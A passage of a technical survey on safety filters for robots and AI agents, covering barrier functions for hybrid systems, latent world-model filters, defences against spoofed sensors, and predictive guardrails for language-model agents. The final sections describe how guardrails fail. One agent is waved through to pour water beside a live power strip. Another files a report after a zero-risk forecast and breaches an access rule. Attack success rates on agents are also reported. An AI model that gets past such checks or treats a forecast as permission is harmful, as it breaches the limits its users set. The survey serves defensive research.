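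The real robot reached the goal without a collision in all ten reported runs, which involved loose ground and people pushing or holding it. The runs used two different leg controllers. This is encouraging, but ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 26%. In further tests, the robot coped with slippery plastic film laid in front of the overhang, although the planner had no information about the film. When someone dragged the robot back towards the overhang, the planner switched to crawling again.

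These runs show that a planner can choose between known modes in real time and recover from a push. They are weaker evidence about contact, the most abrupt part of walking, because the planner only chooses between whole gaits and leaves each footfall to the leg controller and the disturbance bound. A motion-capture system tracked the robot, and the planner had a map of the obstacles in advance. Borquez and colleagues call the need for this map a main limitation.

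### Barrier functions for flows and jumps

Barrier functions can handle resets as well, with one condition for the motion between jumps and another for the jumps. Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems*, prove this for systems whose states may lie on curved spaces, such as the circle of a pendulum's angles. A model in their framework has a flow set, where the state moves continuously, and a jump set, where it may be reset. Written with h positive on the safe side, their conditions are:

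- Between jumps, h must not fall at states just outside the safe set.
- After a jump from a safe state, h must be at least zero.
- A jump must land in the flow set or the jump set, so that the model still applies afterwards.

The condition on jumps limits where the state lands but not how far h falls. A drop in h from 5 to 0.1 is acceptable, but a drop from 0.1 to −0.1 is not. The hybrid filter does not need the reserve that a sampled filter keeps for the largest possible drop, because the model specifies where jumps happen and how they change the state.

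The only remaining smoothness requirement is that h be locally Lipschitz where the state moves continuously. The filter's output doesn't have to be continuous, which matters because the solution to a barrier filter's optimisation problem can jump even when the problem's data are smooth. But the basic theorem only states that any trajectory that exists stays in the safe set. Ensuring that a trajectory exists and doesn't end after a finite time requires further conditions.

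Their example is a simulated pendulum that swings against a wall. The filter must keep the pendulum's energy between 0.46 and 1.16. It controls a force during the swing and the coefficient of restitution, the fraction of speed that the pendulum keeps when it bounces. The original controller always uses a coefficient of 0.8. If the pendulum hits the wall with an energy of 0.6, of which 0.06 is potential energy, the bounce leaves 0.06 + 0.8² × 0.54 ≈ 0.41, which is below the minimum. A coefficient of at least 0.86 would satisfy the general condition, but in this example Jirwankar and colleagues use a stricter one that allows no change in energy at impact, so the coefficient has to be 1.

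The filter kept the pendulum's energy in the permitted range. Without it, the pendulum lost energy at every bounce, and the bounces came faster and faster, with infinitely many in a finite time. This is called Zeno behaviour, and it is a common difficulty with hybrid models because a simulation that computes one jump at a time can never get past it. Few real machines can adjust how bouncy a wall is, so the example illustrates the theory more than it suggests an application.

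### When the model gets a switch wrong

The hybrid methods replace a bound on rates of change with knowledge of every mode, guard and reset map. Small errors in this knowledge can have large effects. Suppose a foot comes down at 0.5 m/s and the floor is 1 cm higher than in the model. The foot lands 20 ms early and stops. For those 20 ms, the model's velocity is wrong by the full 0.5 m/s. If the floor were only 1 mm higher, the velocity error would be the same but would last 2 ms. These errors would hardly affect a filter that compares only positions, but one that limits contact forces could be badly wrong.

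A missing mode is worse, because the filter has no dynamics for it. A reachability computation without an icy mode uses the car's dry stopping distance even on ice, however fine the grid. The quadruped's planner had no mode for plastic film either, but the film's effect was small enough to fit within the disturbance bound. A bound large enough to cover ice would have to allow for weak braking on every road, so the car would have to drive slowly even on dry ones.

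The same gap can disable the estimator that identifies the machine's current mode for the filter. Such an estimator typically keeps a probability for each mode and multiplies it by how well the mode explains each new observation. If the true mode starts at 0.1% and makes each observation ten times as likely as the alternatives do, its probability reaches about 50% after three observations and 99% after five. A mode that starts at zero stays there whatever the sensors measure. *Support-Safe Variational Hybrid Filtering for Contact-Mode and Sparse-Law Recovery* (2026) describes this failure in robots that touch and push objects. An estimator that rules out a possible contact change permanently loses track of what the robot is doing. The paper's method, VHYDRO, keeps some probability on every feasible change, though this helps only with modes that someone has listed. In the paper's tests, VHYDRO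 remained usable when much of the scene was hidden from view, while a version without this precaution collapsed.

The remaining option for modes that nobody has listed is to detect when the model stops fitting. *Physical AI* recommends monitors that compare predictions with measurements and trigger a response when the difference grows too large. It also cautions that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid. A car's model can match its motion closely for an hour on dry asphalt and still be wrong on the ice ahead. The monitor can react only once the tyres have begun to slip, when the stopping distance is already 75 m longer.

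## Tests with wrong learned models and attacked sensors

A robot's surroundings can change smoothly while the filter's estimate of them jumps, either because a learned model predicts something impossible or because a sensor reports a position far from the true one. Filters that work from camera images are especially prone to impossible predictions because they learn their dynamics, and often their definition of failure, from recordings.

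### How a latent safety filter works

It is hard to write equations for a bag spilling its contents or a tower of blocks falling over. Designers can instead train a latent world model on recorded images and build the filter on top of it. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, describe the parts that this takes besides the dynamics model:

- An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z, the latent state.

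- A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, is positive for safe states and negative for failures.

As in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the filter then needs V, the worst value of ℓ that lies ahead under the best actions:

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted next state. A grid cannot cover a latent state with hundreds of numbers, so reinforcement learning estimates V, along with a fallback policy, from trajectories that the world model generates. In operation, the filter passes an action if V is above a small threshold at the predicted next state.

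A classifier gives only a weak indication of how close a failure is, because its training labels are only "safe" and "failed". Agrawal and colleagues replace it with a score for how similar the current latent state is to an image of the failure to avoid. The score rises gradually as the robot approaches that failure, and the user can choose how close the robot may get. With either method, V is unreliable if the predictions behind it are wrong.

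### A predicted escape from failure

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid a circle and a rectangle. The training data contained no drives into the rectangle. When they used the model to predict such a drive, it predicted that the car would enter the rectangle and then reappear in a safe place outside it.

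V makes this error worse because it takes the maximum over actions. If even one action leads to a predicted escape, V counts the state as safe, and the fallback policy learns to choose that action. The error also spreads backwards to every state from which the car can reach the rectangle.

Their remedy, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state, each giving a mean and a spread. The uncertainty u is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. It is large when the networks disagree, but not when they all agree that the outcome is noisy. The new safety margin is

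min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

with a positive constant κ, so a transition counts as a failure if u exceeds the threshold ε.

The UNISafe test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. Each row covers 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
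| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate compared with runs without a filter, but one run in five still failed. With the cruder measure, which does not separate disagreement from noise, slightly fewer runs failed but far more went unfinished.

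On a real robot arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. Fewer of the sequences toppled it with UNISafe than with the filter that ignores uncertainty.

Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction, a statistical method that picks a threshold from held-out data. It guarantees that most transitions in familiar trajectories fall below ε, which limits false alarms, but not that unfamiliar transitions land above it. In a test with the simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% when ε was raised by 0.3. They also caution that a prediction can be wrong even in familiar territory, where u is small.

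### Using the prediction error itself

Cao and Bansal (2026) tested for this weakness in *When World Models Lie*. Their simulated car drives into a slippery region where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks in the UNISafe ensemble had all learned the normal speed, so their predictions still agreed, and u stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A second adaptive filter, ACoFi, checks whether the value function is consistent with its training target. It also failed, because both came from the same wrong model.

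Cao and Bansal instead measure each prediction's error one step later, as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one encoded from the new camera image. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius, then searches within that radius of the next predicted state for the lowest value of V. It passes the proposed action only if this value is above the threshold. In the slippery region, the error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

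The next test used a real robot arm to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, with 480 runs across four filters. The runs replayed recorded throws, half of which had originally missed.

- Under normal conditions, every filter rescued many of the failing throws.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe still rescued many. The other two mostly failed.
- When the camera images were ten steps old, about 0.7 s, the new filter rescued twice as many throws as the next best.

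Each of these comparisons uses only 20 failing throws per filter. In a separate simulation with deliberately mismatched models, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, while the new filter completed the most tasks.

### Whether the warning can come in time

A prediction error appears only after a prediction has failed. In the slippery region, the error appeared early enough because the car began to outrun its predictions some distance before the obstacle. The arm's jerk also began before the tomato left the pan. But if a crate lands 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the first large prediction error comes from the same image that reveals the crate, and by then the car can no longer stop.

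The filter also needs time to respond to the error, and it needs more time after a long run of small errors. Its radius covers all but a share α of the past errors, with a target of 20% for α. With the robot's settings, each error outside the radius lowers α by 4 percentage points, and each error inside raises it by 1 point. Suppose α is at 20% after 100 small errors, and then every error is large. The radius grows to include the large errors only at the fourth one, 0.2 s after the first at 15 decisions per second. If α were at 20% after only ten small errors, one large error would be enough.

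Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings from the robot test, the error exceeds it in at most 62 of a run's 100 steps, with probability at least 75%. The bound assumes that the run resembles the calibration runs, but the filter's interventions can make it differ. The bound also doesn't restrict when these steps occur, and a single one at the wrong moment can be enough to lose the tomato. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees.

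UNISafe can act earlier because it calculates u before the robot moves, but it misses errors when its networks agree on a wrong prediction. The two signals could complement each other, but neither helps with a sudden event that has no warning signs. For that, the filter needs a safety margin already in place. Cao and Bansal's filter has one at the start of each run, when it has few errors to learn from and uses the largest radius it allows.

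### When the latent state leaves out the obstacle

An encoder can also give safe and unsafe scenes nearly the same latent state. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) study a ball that a planner steers through a simulated maze with one randomly placed block. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same push is safe in one scene and leads to a collision in the other. In the latent space of an ordinary world model, the typical distance between the two scenes of a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between unrelated scenes. Safety is therefore almost discontinuous as a function of the latent state, even though the block is plainly visible in the images.

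A filter has to make the same decision for both members of such a pair, so to avoid the collision it must also refuse the safe push. To measure how often this happens, Mootz and colleagues divide latent states and actions into cells and compute the overlap, which is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards has to refuse every cell that contains one, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions it can refuse.

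They compared three places to use the safety labels in training. Their filters were trained classifiers, which can make different decisions within a cell and so can refuse less than the overlap. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazards.

| Safety labels train | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Hazards from the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
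| A classifier on a finished world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| The world model as well | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. The separate encoder cut the collision rate to about 7%.

All three filters meet the 2% target on average, but the first accepts about one in seven of the hazards that the block causes. Its average stays within the target because it makes fewer errors on the walls, whose danger it can judge from the ball's position and speed. An average error rate can thus hide a high error rate for one kind of obstacle. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many cells, it fell to 84–86% for the first design and 37% for the third, but the ranking did not change. The calibration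 used random pushes, so the 2% rate may not hold for the pushes a planner proposes. Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model.

### Why physics does not limit a false reading

Attacked sensors can produce larger jumps than wrong learned models. A drone flying at 20 m/s moves 1 m in a sampling period of 0.05 s, but a falsified position reading has the form y = x + e, where x is the true position and the error e is not limited by how the drone can move. Suppose the drone's software moves its position estimate 30% of the way from the predicted position to each new reading. A reading that is wrong by 1 km then shifts the estimate by 300 m in one period.

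Software can discard readings that jump further than the drone could have flown. This check misses false readings that change at a plausible rate, and their error can still grow large over time. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, therefore put no limit on the size or timing of the false signals. They assume only that at most s of the p sensors are affected and that the set of affected sensors does not change.

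### Acting safely for every plausible state

Under that assumption, at least p − s sensors are free from attack, but it is not known which ones. For every group of p − s sensors, the filter looks for a state consistent with all the group's recent readings and the commands the machine has carried out. If there is none, the group must contain an attacked sensor, and the filter discards the group. Each remaining group supplies one or more plausible states, and the combined set always includes the true state.

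Suppose three sensors measure the same position and at most one gives a false reading. If they read 2, 2 and 7, the true position must be 2, because at least two readings are correct and only the 2s agree. With only two sensors, reading 2 and 7, either value could be true. In general, suppose at most s of p sensors are attacked. If any p − 2s sensors are enough to determine the state, only one plausible state remains. If p − s sensors are needed, there may be several plausible states, but only finitely many. With less redundancy, an attack may go undetected, and there can be infinitely many plausible states.

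The filter then looks for an action that meets the barrier condition for every plausible state, but such an action may not exist. For example, if the plausible states include the drone flying fast towards the left wall and towards the right wall, no single thrust is safe for both.

Tan and colleagues simulated a vehicle with two sensors for each of its two positions and two velocities. With three of the eight sensors false, four plausible states remained, and the filter kept the vehicle inside its limits without knowing which was true. The guarantee that the theory gives before the vehicle starts is much weaker. It covers one false sensor, and the example safe set limits only the velocities, because a false sensor can leave the position uncertain by any amount.

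The computation also grows quickly, from 56 groups to check at every step when three of eight sensors are false to 38,760 when six of twenty are.

### Drone tests

In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) added measurement noise to the theory and ran the method on a quadrotor. Noise turns each plausible state into a small box of states, and the filter adds a margin to cover the box. The quadrotor flew at constant height with two copies of each position and velocity reading. The filter can handle any false signal on one of these eight readings, provided a safe action exists.

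The drone had to stay inside a square 6 m wide. Its ordinary safety filter failed when one position reading froze at 2.5 m, shrank to a quarter of its true value, or shifted by 1.5 m. Random noise on the reading did not push the drone out. After Tan and colleagues switched on the secure filter, the drone returned to the square and resumed its route in all these cases, although it kept further from one side when the reading was shifted. In an earlier simulation with a 12 m square, a shift of 0.5 m was harmless even with the ordinary filter.

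These flights were a less demanding test than they seem. The second set of readings was an exact software copy of the first, so the two agreed until Tan and colleagues altered one. Independent sensors would always disagree slightly, which would make a false reading harder to identify. The secure filter also started only after the false signal had begun, so the flights tested recovery more than prevention. When the filter found no action that was safe for every plausible state, it commanded the drone to stop in the air, which works for a quadrotor but not for an aeroplane.

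Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, extend the method to nonlinear systems. The extended method needs no bound on the false signal, but it again needs a Lipschitz constant for the system's dynamics. The filter reconstructs a state from a short time ago, known to within δ, and calculates forward to the present. The uncertainty grows during this calculation as it does in the plain Lipschitz tube. With a constant L of 1.02 and a model error of 1 mm per step, an uncertainty of 5 cm grows to about 11 cm in 25 steps. The filter multiplies the result by L and by the Lipschitz constant of h to get its margin.

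In the simulation, a wheeled vehicle stayed within a 6 m wide band although two of its five sensors gave false readings. Any three sensors are enough to determine the vehicle's state, except when it stands still or drives exactly along a coordinate axis. The safety guarantee also depends on the filter finding a safe action at every step.

### Small perturbations of every input

Counting false sensors does not help when a machine relies on a single camera and an attacker can change every pixel slightly. A neural network that estimates the machine's position from the image can turn these small changes into a large error. Defences for this case assume that each input is wrong by at most ε.

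Measurement-robust barrier functions are one such defence. As *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) summarises them, they guarantee safety as long as the perception error stays within a known bound. To do this, they tighten the barrier condition by a margin that must grow with the error.

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) combines a bound on the network's output with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. At each step, a verification program encloses the network between two linear functions, guaranteeing limits on its output for every image within ε of the one received. Unlike an estimate from samples, these limits hold even if the output changes sharply somewhere in that range. The filter widens them by the network's ordinary error to get a box that contains the true state. It passes an action if every state in the box would stay in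 the safe set under the worst disturbance. Otherwise, it picks the action with the best worst-case outcome.

They tested GUARDIAN on three simulated systems:

- **An aircraft taxiing by camera.** The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.021. Without the filter, the aircraft left the runway. With it, the aircraft stayed on, as did 100,000 simulated variations of the run.
- **A vehicle that measures its distance to four landmarks.** Each distance could be wrong by up to 0.05. An ordinary reachability filter let some runs leave the safe area, while GUARDIAN kept all of them inside.
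- **A system with a single state variable.** Rober and colleagues used it to compare GUARDIAN with barrier methods, at perturbations of 0.1 and 0.2.

In the taxiing test, the box of possible states suddenly grew and extended outside the safe set for about 3 m of travel. The filter then had no action that was safe for every state in the box. The aircraft still stayed on the runway because full right rudder improved the position of every state in the box, and the aircraft could still recover from its true state.

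In the one-variable system, a perturbation of 0.1 shifts the estimated state by about 0.4 near the lower limit but only about 0.02 near the upper one, so a single bound that covers the largest error is needlessly cautious near the upper limit. A robust barrier function with such a bound stayed equally far from both limits. An adaptive version came closer and crossed the lower limit. GUARDIAN worked at perturbations of both 0.1 and 0.2. The measurement-robust version stayed safe at 0.1 but was more cautious than GUARDIAN, and at 0.2 its optimisation failed because no valid measurement-robust barrier function existed.

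Its proof covers machines that have a single control input or can be split into parts that do. The proof assumes that, near the edge of the safe set, one direction of control is safe for all neighbouring states. It also assumes that the box is small enough for such a common direction to exist, which the filter has to check while running. The car heading for a pillar violates the second assumption if the box extends to both sides of the pillar's centre line.

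The tests allowed the following corruption:

| Test | False sensors, error of any size | Error allowed on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle, linear theory | 3 of 8 | Small noise |
| Quadrotor | 1 of 8 | Bounded noise |
| Simulated wheeled vehicle | 2 of 5 | None in the theory |
| GUARDIAN, taxiing | None | 0.021 per pixel value |
| GUARDIAN, landmarks | None | 0.05 per distance |
| GUARDIAN, one variable | None | 0.1 and 0.2 |

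The number of false sensors and the size of the perturbation are both assumptions, and either can be wrong. One false radio signal can mislead two satellite receivers on the same drone, so false sensors are easy to undercount. A sticker on a camera lens changes a few pixels by far more than 0.021, so GUARDIAN's guarantee no longer applies.

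## Tests of predictive guardrails for software agents

In a software agent, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) writes commands that other software carries out, for example to edit files, send payments or operate a phone. A predictive guardrail checks each command before it runs, much as a safety filter checks a motor command, but no law of physics limits how much a single software command can change.

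### From motor commands to text commands

The parts of a safety filter have these counterparts in two kinds of agent:

| Part | Car | Agent that pays bills | Agent that manages files |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Position, speed, obstacles | Balance and payments due | Files, permissions, running programs |
| Action | Braking or steering | A transfer | A typed command |
| Safety margin | Stopping margin in metres | Balance above an agreed minimum | No natural measure |
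| Fallback | Full braking | Cancel or postpone a payment | Stop, or restore a backup |
| Time between decisions | 0.1 s | One command | One command |

A bank account that holds $1,200 and must never fall below $800 has a margin of $400. One transfer can take this margin to −$800, whereas the car's margin could shrink by at most 2 m per sampling period. Checking more often does not help, because the agent changes nothing between commands. In the formula for sampled control, the whole reserve has to cover J, the largest drop one command can cause. If the bank caps transfers at $300, J is $300, and the $400 margin is enough for any single transfer.

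The reserve has to cover only what the filter cannot predict, such as a fee that appears after the agent clicks "confirm". A transfer needs no reserve if the filter can read its amount, because the filter can then calculate the resulting balance.

File commands are harder for predictive guardrails. `rm -r old/reports` deletes one folder inside the folder "old". With a space after "old", `rm -r old /reports` deletes all of "old" and a separate folder at the top level of the disk. The commands differ by one character, but a thousand safe runs of the first are no evidence that the second is safe. A useful safety margin is also hard to define. The number of important files lost stays at zero until a command deletes them, so it gives no warning.

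Unlike a car, a software agent can usually wait between commands, and its guardrail can sometimes try a command on a copy of the system first. But stopping is not always safe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) object that most guardrails for language models can only refuse, which does not help an agent steering a car towards an obstacle. They want a guardrail to have a fallback policy, as a safety filter does.

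### Whether language models are continuous

Every function of text is technically continuous, because two different texts are never arbitrarily close to each other. This kind of continuity does not help a filter. If the function's outputs are bounded, it also has a Lipschitz constant per changed character, but that constant is at least as large as the biggest jump a one-character change can cause.

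The model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers and processes these lists with functions that are continuous but can be very steep. In the attention step, it replaces each token's numbers with a weighted average over all the tokens. In a simplified version with one number per token, token i has a weight proportional to e^(x₁xᵢ) in the average for token 1. If there are three tokens with values 0, a and −a, the average changes at a rate of (2a² + 1)/3 as the first number changes. This rate is 67 at a = 10 and 6,667 at a = 100, so there is no Lipschitz constant unless something limits the numbers. Real models limit the numbers by rescaling them, but the resulting constant can still be too large to be useful.

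Choosing the next token adds a true jump. The model gives every possible token a score. If it always picks the highest, scores of 2.001 for "left" and 2.000 for "right" produce "left", and raising the score for "right" by 0.002 produces "right". If it picks at random according to the scores, the probabilities change smoothly, but each pick is still a single token. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so one changed token can lead to a completely different command.

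The risk estimate from a guardrail built on a language model can jump in the same way. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household agent that had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the pour and advised the agent to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation did not allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the guardrail put the risk at 0.45, below its threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live and only the history that the guardrail read had changed. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check. This single case does not show how common such jumps are.

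### A value function trained on outcomes

Pandya and colleagues carry Hamilton-Jacobi reachability over to language-model agents. Their margin ℓ measures outcomes in the world, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in an account, and ignores how dangerous the agent's text sounds. The agent sees only text, so its internal state z is a summary of what it has read and done. As in the latent filters for robots, V(z) is the smallest margin that lies ahead under the best actions. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which links the value of one state to that of the next:

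V(z) = max over actions of min { ℓ(s′), V(z′) },

where s′ is the state of the world after the action and z′ is the agent's new internal state. (If the outcome is uncertain, the equation uses the average of V(z′).)

Suppose an account is $400 above its minimum, a $500 bill is due after two more commands, and the agent can get $150 back by canceling an order. If it cancels now and then does nothing, the margin rises to $550 and stays there until the bill reduces it to $50, so the value is $50. If the agent makes an $80 purchase and then cancels the order, the margin goes to $320, $470 and finally −$30. A check of the next balance alone would allow the purchase, but the value function gives it −$30.

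To learn these values in simulation, they use a discounted version of the equation:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s′) + γ · min { ℓ(s′), max over next actions of Q(z′, a′) }.

Q(z, a) is the value of taking action a, and γ is 0.99. Repeated updates with the original equation may not converge to one answer, but each exact update with this version shrinks the remaining error by at least 1%. The guardrail allows an action if its Q is positive. Otherwise it uses the fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest Q.

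An agent may write many tokens before anything happens in the world. The training therefore changes the margin only when the agent finishes its answer, and does not discount the earlier tokens. Pandya and colleagues also restrict the fallback to words that are plausible under the original model, because a model trained only to maximise safety easily starts to produce gibberish.

The Bellman equation, like reachability for hybrid systems, allows jumps of any size, but smoothness matters in training. The network is trained on only a sample of situations and has to estimate the values of the others, which is much easier if similar texts lead to similar outcomes.

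### Driving, shopping and giving advice

Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, with about a billion parameters, as a guardrail called ReGuard. In their driving simulation, it takes a written description of a road with two obstacles and outputs "left", "straight" or "right". According to the prompt, the car moves at 10 m/s and covers about 5 m per decision. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, so each decision can shrink it by at most 5 m. In the test below, each guardrail's fallback drove the car alone.

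| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the exact state instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on another language model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the version that knew the exact state. Its monitor was weaker than its driving. The monitor correctly passed 99% of the actions from which the fallback could recover, but caught only 56% of those from which it could not. The untrained models in the table are now old, so the results are better evidence that training on outcomes helps than that current models would perform poorly.

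ReGuard also raised the success rates of three other language models that drove the car. For comparison, Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor to recognise only whether the next step would end in a crash. This monitor helped little, even with a fallback that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when driving alone. The car's turning radius is 12 m, so a warning 5 m before the obstacle often comes too late to steer around it.

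In the shopping test, the agent had to get a cart below a $50 budget with at most five clicks, each removing one item. The margin, which is the budget minus the cart total, changes by the full price of an item, so removing a $68.50 case of ginger ale takes it from −$18.50 to $50. But the page lists every price in advance, and removing an item can only improve the margin. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, while three small models without safety training succeeded with four or five. These differences are weak evidence because the test used only eight carts.

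In the driver-assistance test, ReGuard could only give advice, and another language model played the human driver. One version of the driver followed advice only if it sounded urgent, so a single word could change the steering. When ReGuard stepped in only as needed, the ordinary driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and the urgency-dependent driver's rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard stepped in at 62% of decisions with the ordinary driver and 72% with the other. Pandya and colleagues had put the correct steering action in ReGuard's prompt, so this test measures only how well it persuades the driver.

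None of the three tests includes a case like the mistyped deletion. The driving margin changes gradually, and the shopping margin jumps only by known amounts in the safe direction.

### Guardrails that forecast in words

Most software tasks have no numerical margin, and several systems from 2026 instead ask a language model to describe what an action will lead to.

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a predictive guardrail for agents that operate a computer. Before each action, a language model reads a text description of the screen, the task, a set of safety rules and the last few steps. It forecasts the next screen and the action's effect on the rest of the task, then lists the rules the action would break. A formula turns this list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the guardrail explains the danger, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another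 action. Chen and colleagues do not simulate several screens in a row because the predicted screens would drift away from the real ones, much as the error tube around a robot's plan grows with every step.

In one example, an agent changes a computer's main Python version to get one project running. The project works, but other programs that depended on the old version break. A guardrail that checks only the current screen would treat the change as a harmless upgrade.

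*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that runs on the server providing an agent's tools. It divides states into safe, critical and unsafe. In a critical state, nothing has failed yet, but at least one action could cause a failure. These categories replace the safety margin, and a state can go from safe to critical in one step. The guardrail predicts the state after each tool call and blocks the call if that state is unsafe. Otherwise, it hides tools that would be dangerous in the new state before the agent chooses again. In one example, the forecast missed that a search for a guest had returned an ambiguous result, so the email tool remained available. The guardrail still blocked the agent's later attempt to email private access records to the wrong person.

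In a counterpart to the backup-plan argument, they claim that every state outside the unsafe set offers an action with no risk of entering it. This holds if each action has only one possible outcome, but it can fail otherwise, because the definition calls a state unsafe only if it has already failed or if every action leads to the unsafe set with certainty. If every action carries a 50% risk instead, the state does not count as unsafe, although no risk-free action exists.

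In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) train a single model to summarise how an agent's run is likely to continue and then use that summary to judge the run's safety. In the best version, half of a summary's reward depends on how well it matches what happened next, and half on whether it leads to the right judgement.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) protects agents that operate phones, where one wrong tap can make a purchase or delete data. A model describes the predicted next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, the guardrail refuses the action and the task ends, with no way to recover.

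| System | Measure | Without the guardrail | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | Tasks within the safety rules, attacks on web agents | 54.8% | 97.6% |
| SafePred | Tasks within the safety rules, desktop work | 87% | 99% |
| SafeMCP | Safety score, GPT-4o with simulated tools | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| SafeMCP | Usefulness score, same test | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| JANUS | Successful attacks, long computer tasks | 84.2% | 7.5% |
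| JANUS | Successful attacks, agents with tools | 16.6% | 5.4% |
| SeerGuard | Cost of harmful and refused actions | 0.347 | 0.135 |

These are large improvements, but it is less clear how much of them comes from looking ahead. Chen and colleagues selected 44 desktop tasks with delayed risks, the kind for which they designed SafePred. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. It also followed the rules in all 44 when the prompt included a general safety instruction, but then it completed only one of the tasks. SafePred's main advantage over the instruction on these tasks is that the agent still gets work done. Across all desktop tasks, the agent with SafePred used about 1.9 times as many tokens and took three times as long as the agent without a guardrail.

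### Advice, enforcement and corrupted forecasts

Zhao and colleagues studied the steps between forecast and action by comparing agents that received no forecasts, agents that could request a forecast and ignore it, and agents whose actions had to pass a forecast-based check. For the third group, the guardrail treated every revised action as new, even if only one argument had changed. By default, the same language model produced both the actions and the forecasts.

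One test environment consists of office-style workflows with limits on tools and data. The scores run from 0 to 100. "Adherence" measures how well the agent kept within the limits, and "completion" measures how much of the task it finished.

| Agent | Adherence, no forecasts | Adherence, advice | Adherence, enforced | Completion, no forecasts | Completion, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
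| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Enforcement raised adherence for all four agents. Advice had no consistent effect. In the other environment, which simulated household tasks, enforcement raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but lowered it by 0.6 to 7.1 points for the other three agents.

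Some of these differences may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never called the forecasting tool in the household test, yet its share of safe successes was 5.5 points lower when the tool was available, so either chance or the tool's mere availability caused the drop. Qwen's results in the workflows are firmer. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models as forecasters, each with its own run without forecasts. Advice again lowered adherence, by 5.9 and 4.8 points, and enforcement raised it by 2.7 and 3.7 points.

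The agents often used advice badly. In the workflows, they asked for it in 25% to 47% of runs and changed their next action about nine times out of ten, but few changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Agents tended to treat a forecast of zero risk as permission. One agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast because filing would be irreversible. The forecast showed no violation, so the agent filed the report, and the evaluation then recorded a breach of an access rule.

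Enforcement used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without forecasts in the workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks, because the agent had to revise blocked actions and the forecaster had to reprocess the history each time.

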